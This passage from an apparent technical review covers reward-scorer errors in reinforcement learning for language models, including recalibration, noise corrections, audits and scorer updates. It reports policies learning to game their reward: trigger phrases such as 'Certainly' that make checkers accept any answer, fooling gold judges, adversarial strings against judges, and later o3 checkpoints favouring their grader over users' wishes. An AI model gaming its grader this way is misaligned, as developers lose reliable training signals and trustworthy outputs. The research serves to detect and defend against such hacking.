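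The Brier term still relies on the scorer to decide which answers are right. If the scorer makes mistakes, the policy learns to predict whether the scorer will accept an answer, not whether the answer is correct. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, a policy that is right half the time maximizes its reward by stating a confidence of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 55%. If it has found a phrase that makes the scorer accept any answer, it maximizes its reward by using the phrase and stating 100%.

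### Models that side with their grader

A policy can exploit a particular phrase or tone without any general tendency to seek high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning also produces that general tendency. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader rewarded.

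The result comes from one run of one model, and the conflict was artificial. But if the tendency is common, how often an error occurs at first is a less reliable guide to how dangerous it is. The arithmetic policies had to produce a trigger by chance before training could reinforce it, but a model that already tries to satisfy its grader could work out what the grader accepts and write that from the start.

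## Recalibrating the scorer's output

A developer can correct a frozen scorer's output without changing its weights. The usual method is to label some responses, fit a function that converts scores into success rates, and train the policy on the converted scores. A hundred labels can be enough. But most of these functions leave the order of the responses unchanged, so they don't help when the scorer ranks a bad response above a good one.

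### Fitting a map from scores to probabilities

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect responses similar to those the policy will write, and label each one good or bad.
2. Score them, and fit a map from the score to the probability that a response is good.
3. Test the map on labelled responses to different questions.
4. Freeze the map together with the scorer, and use its output as the reward.

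Three kinds of recalibration map are common. Temperature scaling converts a score p to log-odds, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), divides by a number T, and converts the result back with the logistic function σ. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. This helps when scores are too extreme, but it can't correct a scorer that is too generous at every level, because a score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5.

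A Platt fit adds a shift:

reward = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Developers choose a and b to minimize the average log loss, which is −log(reward) for a good response and −log(1 − reward) for a bad one. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T. For a scalar reward model, whose score can be any number, the raw score replaces logit(p).

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of an answer being right never falls as its score rises. Suppose four equal groups of answers have scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the shares of right answers are 20%, 60%, 40% and 90%, respectively. The two middle groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 0.5. It can fit almost any shape of miscalibration, but with few labels it also fits chance variation.

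Agnihotri and Kapoor made Platt fits for two judges, using the same 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems. One was their main judge, which has a trained output layer, and the other reads the probabilities of answer letters. The table applies the two fits to four scores:

| Raw score | Main judge (a = 1.04, b = −0.56) | Letter-probability judge (a = 0.72, b = −0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
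| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Both judges' scores were too high. Correcting the main judge took little more than a downward shift, while the other judge's scores were also too extreme. Two parameters were nearly enough for the main judge. Training a new output layer on 1,600 labels lowered its Brier score on the PPE benchmark only from 0.179 to 0.177.

None of these maps can repair a wrong ranking. Temperature scaling and a Platt fit with a > 0 preserve the order, and isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses a pair. If bad answers containing a certain phrase score 0.95 and good answers score 0.8, the bad ones will still score at least as high as the good ones after any of these corrections.

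The fit can still affect training, because GRPO depends on the gaps between scores. For the letter-probability judge, the fit widens the gap between 0.80 and 0.95 from 0.15 to 0.24 and narrows the gap between 0.20 and 0.50 from 0.30 to 0.17. Uniformly rescaling the scores, by contrast, often has no effect or is equivalent to changing λ, as shown earlier.

### Option order and length

A correction can change the ranking of answers only if it uses information besides the score. Averaging over option orders gets this information by querying the judge twice, once in each order. Suppose a judge gives answer X a score of 0.90 when "correct" is the first option and 0.60 when it is the second, and gives answer Y 0.80 and 0.78. X scores higher in the first order, but Y has the higher average, 0.79 to 0.75. The effect of averaging depends on the judge. Without it, the main judge lost at most 0.8 points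 of accuracy, far less than the letter-probability judge did.

Response length can also be used to correct scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward model's score is a quality term plus a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus by averaging the scores of responses of similar length, then subtract it from each response's score. For example, suppose a long answer scores 5.0 and a short one 4.6, while answers of those lengths average 4.2 and 3.4. The corrected scores are 0.8 and 1.2, so the short answer now ranks higher.

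The correction used locally weighted regression, which fits a line through the scores of responses of similar length and gives the closest ones the most weight. It needs no quality labels, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Combining the method with a simple length penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points, and the largest loss for any model was about one point.

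Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO training. The resulting policies had win rates about 9.5 percentage points higher with Llama-3-8B and 7 points higher with Gemma-2-9B than policies trained on the original scores. The benchmark adjusts for length, so it suits this correction. The scorer also rated a fixed set of responses, so the policy could not learn to exploit remaining errors by generating new responses for it to score.

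The method assumes that length is unrelated to quality, which can be badly wrong in mathematics. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues found that their frozen critic's average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for the longest. Accuracy fell slightly further, from 0.92 to 0.14. Subtracting the average score at each length would therefore have removed mostly real information about correctness.

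They used 512 labelled responses to separate the two effects. Within each tenth of the length range, they measured how far correct responses scored from the average for all correct responses, did the same for incorrect ones, and subtracted the mean of the two differences from the scores in that tenth. This removes the part of the length trend that remains when correctness is held fixed. They then converted the corrected scores to 1 or 0 with a cutoff of 0.52. The results matched the answer key for 93.4% of the labelled sample.

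Training runs with parts of this correction missing show what each part does:

| Reward from the critic | Response length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Fell 73% in 100 steps | Fell 17 points in 100 steps |
| Cutoff only | Fell 20% in 100 steps | Fell 4 points in 100 steps |
| Length correction only | Rose 34% in 257 steps | Peaked at 29.2%, ended at 16.2% |
| Both | Stayed within 13% for over 300 steps | Peaked at 25.7%, ended at 21.2% |

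The last two rows give accuracy on AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition on which the policy started at 21.2%. The raw-score run used an earlier critic and policy, but responses also became shorter in a later run with no length correction or cutoff, falling by 35% in 87 steps.

The cutoff kept training stable, even though it can't improve the critic's ranking. The length correction was imperfect, and with a continuous reward the policy could keep gaining from the remaining error. With the cutoff, a response that already passes gets no extra reward for a higher score. But the policy trained with the cutoff had a lower peak than the one trained on continuous scores, which briefly did better than any policy trained on the answer key.

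A policy trained with both parts averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for one trained on the answer key. Both started from 40.0%, so this stage of training added little in either case. The cutoff also became too lenient. At the start, the share of responses it accepted was at most one point above the share that were right, but by step 300 it was about five points above. The critic's ranking showed no significant decline, so only the fit had gone out of date.

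### A calibrated judge as the only reward

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a recalibrated judge in policy training. Their main judge, FxAI-DM, has 26.1 billion parameters and combines the language model Qwen3.8-27B with an output layer trained to choose among named options. That training covered general decisions and used no reward-model data. Both researchers work at FuturixAI, which built the judge, so they are evaluating their employer's product. Others can repeat the test because the judge is publicly available.

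For the Platt fit they used 1,024 answers that four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, had written to mathematics problems. The fit then stayed frozen while Qwen3-1.7B trained for 100 GRPO steps. Three other runs used the same problems and settings but different rewards:

- A coin flip. Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards, so this run measures how much of the gain comes from training alone.
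- The answer key, as an estimate of what a perfect judge would achieve.
- The letter-probability judge, built on the same Qwen3.8-27B model, with the same prompt, averaging over option orders and fitting procedure.

They tested the policies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on two years of AIME:

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
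| Coin flip | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Letter-probability judge | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Main judge | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% |

The main judge's policy beat the coin-flip policy by 4.0 points on MATH500 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.1), so the judge's scores were probably responsible for most of the improvement. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. The difference from the answer key was −0.1 points (interval −1.8 to 1.5). Eight of the test problems also appeared in the calibration data, but leaving them out barely changed the gain.

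The lead of 1.3 points over the letter-probability judge was not significant, since its interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1. Each reward also had only one training run. The intervals reflect variation between test problems, so they don't show how much the results would change with a different random seed. Even testing the same saved policy twice gave 74.9% and 73.9%.

As scorers, the two judges differed more clearly. The table gives their accuracy on the 25,600 responses that each one's policy wrote during training:

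| Measure on the policy's own responses | Main judge | Letter-probability judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average score minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Ranked the only right answer in a group first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

Both judges scored the policy's answers too low on average, by a fairly steady margin throughout training. Neither policy showed signs of having learned to inflate its scores.

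Halving the ECE may have done little to improve the policy. Much of the letter-probability judge's error came from generally scoring too low, and subtracting the group mean cancels any error the whole group shares. The difference in ranking matters more, but it could affect only some of the updates because the eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of groups.

The experiment also can't show how much the Platt fit contributed, because both judges had one. Measuring that would take another run with the main judge's raw scores. For this judge the fit was close to a constant shift in log-odds, so policies trained with and without it might be much alike.

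### Hard problems and other subjects

The fit worked less well on harder problems. In the run mentioned earlier, where the policy trained only on problems it usually failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right.

A change in how often answers are right would produce such an error even if the judge worked as before. The odds of an answer being right were 0.56 to 1 in the data used for the fit, where 36% of answers were right, and 0.20 to 1 on the hard problems. If the distribution of scores is unchanged among right answers and among wrong answers, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds at every score by 0.20/0.56, or 0.36. A response with a calibrated score of 0.5 on the original data should then score 0.27 on the hard problems. The same reasoning is consistent with the judge's scores being too low on the full training set, which was much easier for the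 policy.

After 50 steps on the hard problems, the policy trained with the judge scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the same problems with the answer key. The difference is not significant, but the policy trained with the judge also did worse on the training problems, at 19.6% versus 23.0% over the last ten steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge's overconfident probabilities. They propose refitting the judge on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but had not yet tried it.

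Overconfidence may not be the whole explanation. The reward in this run also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error:

reward = q + (1 − q) × 0.5 × progress

where q is the judge's calibrated probability that the final answer is right. A wrong answer with a progress score of 0.5 earns 0.25 even if the judge is certain that it is wrong. Right answers averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, so the gap was much smaller than with the answer key, and part of the reduction came from this formula. The judge also gave more than a third of the right answers a probability below 0.5, which is a failure to recognize good work rather than overconfidence.

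The policy didn't learn to exploit the judge here either. The share of wrong answers that the judge marked correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training.

To see whether the mathematics fit would carry over to other subjects, they applied it to labelled answers from four more parts of PPE. The table shows each judge's ECE before and after the fit:

| Subject | Main judge, before | Main judge, after | Letter-probability judge, before | Letter-probability judge, after |
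|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (used for the fit) | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| Broad exam questions | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Programming | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The fit helped the main judge in every subject and made the other judge worse in every subject except mathematics. A developer therefore can't assume that a fit that helps one judge will help another, even when both are built on the same language model.

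Programming had the largest remaining error for the main judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model reading a program without running it can't detect an unusual input that makes a hidden test fail. Refitting on 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. This lowers the judge's confidence on programs in general but does not identify which ones fail.

### Correcting for known error rates

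If a scorer gives only 1 or 0, there is no scale to recalibrate. But a developer who knows its false-positive rate (FPR) and false-negative rate (FNR) can still adjust the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use what researchers call a backward correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

As before, J = 1 − FPR − FNR. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, J is 0.7, so an accepted response earns 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. On average, a good response then earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 and a bad one earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, the same rewards that a perfect scorer would give.

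A small J makes the corrected rewards very noisy. With an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%, J is 0.1, so an accepted response earns 6 and a rejected one earns −4, although the average reward is still 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones.

The correction shifts and rescales all the rewards together, so dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. They get this estimate by subtracting the variance that scoring errors add. In a small group the estimated variance can be negative, so they replace negative values with a small positive number.

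To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and made half of the correct solutions wrong by changing numbers or adding bugs. For grade-school mathematics, this gave 747 right and 747 wrong solutions. These artificial mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than the policy's own, so the estimated false positive rate may not match the rate during training.

The results below are for GRPO without division. The first four rows show accuracy on grade-school mathematics and the last two on programming:

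| Scorer | FPR | FNR | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2% | 39% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2% | 39% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

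Every policy improved, but perhaps for a simpler reason than the one the theory gives. Subtracting the group mean cancels the FPR term, leaving only the division by J. With a single pair of error rates for all problems, this multiplies every advantage by the same number, which has much the same effect as reducing the KL penalty from λ to Jλ. A run with a weaker KL penalty and no correction would show whether using the error rates helps beyond this rescaling.

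El Mansouri and colleagues added random errors to a perfect scorer, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. The Llama policy trained with the correction reached 71.0%, while one trained without errors reached only 65.7%. A correction that only undid the errors should not beat perfect scores. They suggest that it also acts as a form of regularization.

Correcting the rewards but still dividing by their own standard deviation is mathematically the same as not correcting them, so the advantages should not change. Yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The researchers interpret the fall as evidence that the divisor needs correcting too, but chance is a more likely cause. These results therefore give an idea of how much accuracy varies between runs. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points, which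 is less than the 3.7-point fall.

Gupta and Joshi raise another doubt because these experiments omitted the usual clipping of updates. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points when errors were left uncorrected.

#### Using only the false-negative rate

Cai and colleagues, whose comparison of verifiers appeared earlier, also tested a forward correction, which needs only the FNR. It weights the updates so that they point in the right direction on average, without trying to restore their full size. For example, give accepted responses a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − FNR). With the rates of 20% and 10% used above, the average weights are

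good response: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

bad response: 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7

Training then pushes down the probability of bad responses and applies no direct push to good ones, which gain probability as a result. The FPR affects only the strength of the push, which equals J. The correction doesn't divide by J, so the weights stay small even when the scorer is poor. Subtracting a group mean would also cancel these weights, so the correction has to come after the subtraction.

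Developers can estimate the false negative rate (FNR) during training by having a small language model check about 10% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised results from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats. With real verifiers, the two corrections improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward alone.

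#### Errors that depend on the question

Both corrections assume that every good response has the same chance of rejection and every bad one the same chance of acceptance. A wrong answer key breaks this assumption. If the key gives 12 for a question whose right answer is 15, the scorer rejects every response that gives 15 and accepts every response that gives 12. J is −1 for those two answers, even if it is 0.9 over the whole dataset.

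A correction based on the overall rates can't reverse the direction of training on that question. The backward correction divides by 0.9, which pushes the policy slightly harder toward 12.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested errors of this kind using a model's own wrong answers. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates, as Gupta and Joshi report. Other proposed improvements to the training algorithm did no better than basic GRPO. Ordinary human annotation errors also lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% in a task that turns questions into database queries.

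Separate error rates for each question would solve the problem in principle, and El Mansouri and colleagues leave them to future work. But a developer would have to know the right answer to discover that J is negative for a particular question, and could then correct the answer key instead. In the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong reference answers. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

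## Auditing and updating the scorer during training

A scorer's calibration can go out of date within a single run. For example, the pass mark that Li and colleagues set for their frozen critic was about five points too lenient by step 300. To detect this, a developer has to label some of the policy's current responses and compare the labels with the scores. The developer can also use those labels to update the scorer, and some methods try to update it without new labels.

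### Measuring the scorer on current responses

A simple audit takes about 100 responses from the latest training step and has a trusted grader mark each one good or bad. The grader may be a person, an answer key that the training doesn't use, or a much stronger model. The labels give three measurements to follow from one audit to the next:

- the gap, which is the average score minus the share of responses that are good
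- the false-positive rate (FPR)
- the on-policy ECE

Responses from a standard test set are a poor substitute for the policy's own. The reward model that Lu and colleagues tested ranked a dataset's existing answers well, but it disagreed with people on about 40% of pairs when the pairs were two policies' answers to the same prompts. This may be partly because two policies' answers are closer in quality than a dataset's good and bad answers, but GRPO also has to compare answers of similar quality.

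A scorer's error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification* (2026), in which the false positive rate of a verifier without reference answers rose from 32% to 83% as stronger models wrote the responses, though that test involved no policy training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which they also review, measured a similar change during training. Under a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

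Audits have to be frequent enough to catch an error before it spreads. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker with a 10% tolerance, and its false positive rate neared 100% by about step 50, so an audit every 100 steps would have come too late. They also had an exact checker, so they could compute the false positive rate and the true reward at every step from the 256 responses already generated for training.

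### How many labels an audit needs

If a share p of the responses are good, the standard error of that share in a sample of n labels is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and 100 labels, this is 0.05, so a measured gap of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero, just enough to be significant at the usual 95% level. But when the true gap is 0.1, the measured gap will fall below 0.1 in about half of audits, and those audits will miss it. About 200 labels would detect a gap of 0.1 80% of the time, and detecting a gap of 0.05 as reliably would take about 800.

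When a scorer is informative, the developer needs fewer labels if they estimate the gap by subtracting the outcome from the score for each response and averaging the differences. The variance of these differences is the Brier score minus the squared gap. Agnihotri and Kapoor's main judge had a Brier score of 0.077 on its policy's responses, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 for 100 labels. With about 60 labels, the developer would detect a gap of 0.1 four times out of five.

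ECE needs more data. If 100 labels fall evenly into ten bins, each bin has only ten responses, and even a perfectly calibrated scorer will have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. The FPR is also imprecise once the policy is good, because it is calculated only from bad responses, and there are few of them. With 20 bad responses in the sample, an FPR of 10% has a standard error of nearly 7 points. Labeling extra high-scoring responses helps, because responses that successfully exploit the scorer get high scores.

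The sample should include only one response per prompt. If errors on the same prompt have the correlation of 0.53 that Xin measured, 100 labels with eight responses per prompt give only about as much information as 21 independent labels. A developer who runs 20 audits at the 95% level should also expect about one false alarm, so it makes sense to label a second sample before stopping a run.

### Why a second scorer is a weak check

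A second scorer costs much less than new labels, but it may share the first one's errors if both learned from similar data, as Bai and colleagues warned about their own test. A gap between the two scores is a warning, but both scorers can be wrong even when they closely agree.

A more capable judge can have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also learned to fool the gold judge meant to evaluate them. One policy reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. A second model may be more useful for finding signs of exploitation than for producing another score. In the study of eight planted judge biases described earlier, an auditing agent that worked without the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited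 a bias.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. They propose that researchers report the following:

| Topic | Items |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Identity, version and settings; how it extracts answers; the grader used for the final evaluation, listed separately |
| Verifier errors | FPR and FNR, or J with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random or systematic; results of deliberate attempts to fool a model-based verifier |
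| Training | True reward beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; pass@k as well as pass@1; variation between random seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model; results by category |
| Rewards without labels | Accuracy of the rewards themselves, as well as of the answers used in place of a key |
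| Data | Checked reference answers; published verdicts and code |

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, is worth measuring alongside single-attempt accuracy because it shows whether the policy can still find right answers. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, when the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the Qwen policy was right on 64.3% of single attempts but solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. With a perfect checker, it solved 91.0% in 16 attempts. When the trigger was "python", it solved only 4.0%.

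### Using a trusted checker for some training steps

A developer who can run a trusted checker for audits could also use it to score some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating between their faulty checkers and the exact one.

When the faulty checker alone would have made accuracy level off, using the exact checker once every 10 steps kept accuracy rising, though more slowly than with perfect scores. For the error that caused collapse, the same schedule only slightly slowed the decline. Preventing collapse required using the exact checker every second step.

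The policies usually kept using the trigger, and the faulty checker's FPR still rose to 100%, but the policies learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Once every response contains the trigger, the faulty checker's steps produce no advantages, so only the exact checker's steps train the policy. These runs would have looked like failures by FPR alone, so an audit should also track the true reward.

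The pass@k results suggest why collapse is harder to prevent. An exact checker can only reinforce correct answers that the policy still writes. If a policy is correct 0.6% of the time, about 2% of its groups of four answers contain a correct one, and the remaining groups give advantages of zero.

These runs scored up to 128,000 responses over 500 steps, so the two schedules correspond to 12,800 and 64,000 trusted checks. At the price Plesner and colleagues paid for their reference judge, those checks would cost about $1,700 and $8,500. A developer who doesn't know in advance which kind of error the scorer has would have to pay for the more frequent schedule.

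### Fresh labels on current responses

The most direct way to update a scorer is to ask people about the policy's latest responses. Bai and colleagues did this roughly weekly in 2022. They had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained new preference models and policies. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so they collected data from several saved versions at once.

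Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies, but those policies had also benefited from about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for this, Bai and colleagues trained one preference model on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses and another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly between early models, best-of-n selection and the newer policies. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the second model. Its advantage must have come from the kind of data rather than the amount, although the test doesn't separate the effect of the newer policies' responses from that of the best-of-n responses.

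Responses became harder to judge as they improved. The final preference model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons from the early models, 70% from best-of-n selection and 67% from the newer policies. Developers can therefore expect each round of labels to improve the scorer less than the last.

New labels can also fix a known weakness in the scorer. Gupta and Joshi describe *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), which searched for short strings that made a judge accept bad answers, then trained the judge to reject them. This cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that the original judges had caused. A new search still found strings that made the retrained judges accept bad answers 8.75% to 31% of the time.

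### Reweighting the old labels

Human labels are slow and expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues proposed retraining the reward model on its original comparisons with different weights. Comparisons count for more if the current policy is likely to write both responses. The new loss is the average over the old data of

w × [−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

where

w = [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] × [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

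The weight w is the probability of drawing this pair from the current policy, divided by the probability of drawing it from the reference policy that produced the data. The prompts and people's preferences are the same under both policies, so they cancel. If the current policy is three times as likely to write y⁺ and half as likely to write y⁻, w is 1.5. With unlimited data, weighting pairs by w gives the best available reward model for the current policy's responses.

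With limited data, a few very large weights can dominate. If each of 50 tokens in a response has become 10% more likely, the response's ratio is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Multiplying the ratios of two such responses gives a weight of nearly 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so they flattened the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001.

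In their experiments, they trained a policy on 100,000 samples, retrained the reward model for that policy, and repeated the process. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near the latest policy. A larger reward model served as the source of true preferences. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response:

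| Policy and task | Frozen reward model | Reward model retrained twice |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method won in every setting, but a second experiment suggests that the reweighted scorer was not the main reason. It used the 1-billion-parameter policy and one random seed:

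| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO with a frozen reward model | 59.6% |
| The same, resetting the value model and optimizer | 60.0% |
| The same frozen model, with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point of the KL penalty improved results by 7.9 points with the original scorer. Retraining the scorer added another 1.1 to 4.2 points, though results in the main experiment varied by 2 to 3 points between seeds. A small effect from retraining is plausible because the comparison weights were flattened by raising them to a power of 0.001. A comparison that the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to produce still keeps about 90% of its weight, so the scorer was retrained on nearly the same data as before.

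Reweighting also can't train the reward model to give a low score to a trick the policy has learned if none of the old comparisons contains that trick.

### Reward models that read the policy's internal states

Another way to keep the reward model current with the policy is to give it access to the policy's internal representations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) feeds the policy's last-layer activations for every token of a response into a small module added to the reward model. The module combines them with the reward model's own summary of the text, and a scoring head computes the score from the result. The activations influence the score more later in training. Only the module and the head change, so updating them at every step takes little compute.

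The method uses no new human labels. After each policy update, it treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trains the scorer on that pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores within each group of responses.

Huang and colleagues tested variants with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on a chat benchmark for a policy based on Llama 3 8B:

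| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | 22.9% |
| Frozen, without the added module | 28.4% |
| Module added but never trained | 24.4% |
| Random noise in place of the activations | 25.4% |
| Only the scoring head updated, no activations | 31.0% |
| Full method without the preference loss | 31.5% |
| Full method without the spreading term | 32.3% |
| Full method | 34.5% |

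The activations clearly helped. The trained reward model also agreed with human labels on 78.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 72.3% for the original, so it had learned something about quality from pairs it labelled itself. The full method also produced shorter responses than the frozen model, so the policy's gains didn't come from writing more.

Even without the preference loss, the method gained 3.1 of its 6.1 points. RLOO makes larger updates when scores are further apart, so some of the improvement may come from faster learning, as in the experiments on reward variance. Labels from the scorer's own ranking also can't correct a confident mistake. If the scorer ranks an overrated response first, the next update trains the scorer to prefer that response even more.

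An older method that uses similar synthetic preference labels did worse. Ackermann and colleagues tested their own version, which retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses using these labels. Its win rate was lower than ordinary PPO's in three of four settings.

### Choosing which responses to label

A limited labeling budget goes further if people label the responses that the scorer is most likely to get wrong. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for responses on which the scorer and the policy conflict. They sample several responses to a prompt and compute, for each one,

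conflict = |standardized score − standardized log-probability|

The scores and log-probabilities are each standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a prompt's responses. If a response's score is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1 standard deviation below, its conflict is 2.5. The method selects prompts that have a high average conflict and whose responses the scorer and the policy rank differently.

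Liu and colleagues tested this with a policy and a reward model that had each learned about only some kinds of harm. They retrained the reward model on the selected responses, with labels from a gold model standing in for people, and then trained the policy with PPO. For comparison, they labelled the same number of randomly chosen responses:

| Task | No new labels | Random labels | Labels on conflicts |
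|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness (lower is better) | 3.92 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | −2.32 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

Labeling randomly chosen examples achieved about two-thirds of the improvement on harmfulness and three-fifths on helpfulness. The pattern was similar when GPT-4o provided the labels. But in both tasks, random selection worked best with the fewest labels. Better targeting can't explain that, so variation between runs or some harm from training on more labels may account for part of the differences in the table.

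Gupta and Joshi cite *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) as independent evidence for targeting. That paper used labels for 20% of problems and had the policy grade itself on the rest. The labels prevented collapse when the paper's method chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random.

The conflict score is less useful later in training. Under the formula for the best policy, training raises the log-probability of a response in proportion to its score, so the policy's probabilities move toward the scorer's ratings even where those ratings are wrong. Measuring conflict against the original reference policy would avoid this, but Liu and colleagues' algorithm replaces the reference with the newly trained policy after each round. A developer also needs a separate random sample for audits, because responses chosen for conflict would make the scorer look worse than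 it is on average.

### The case for keeping the scorer frozen

Ibarz and colleagues' Atari results favored updating, but every update also gives the policy a new target. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, each new reward model made PPO's value model obsolete, so they had to start a new one. Retraining the reward model every 10,000 samples gave much worse results than retraining it every 100,000, probably because the value model was inaccurate for so much of the run. Each new scorer also needs its own audit, so frequent updates require more labels for checking as well as for training.

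A scorer that learns from the policy can also lose its independence. The clearest evidence comes from rewards based on self-certainty, a measure of how confident a language model is in the tokens of a response. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) compared mathematics training that used self-certainty scores from the frozen original model with training that used scores from the current policy.

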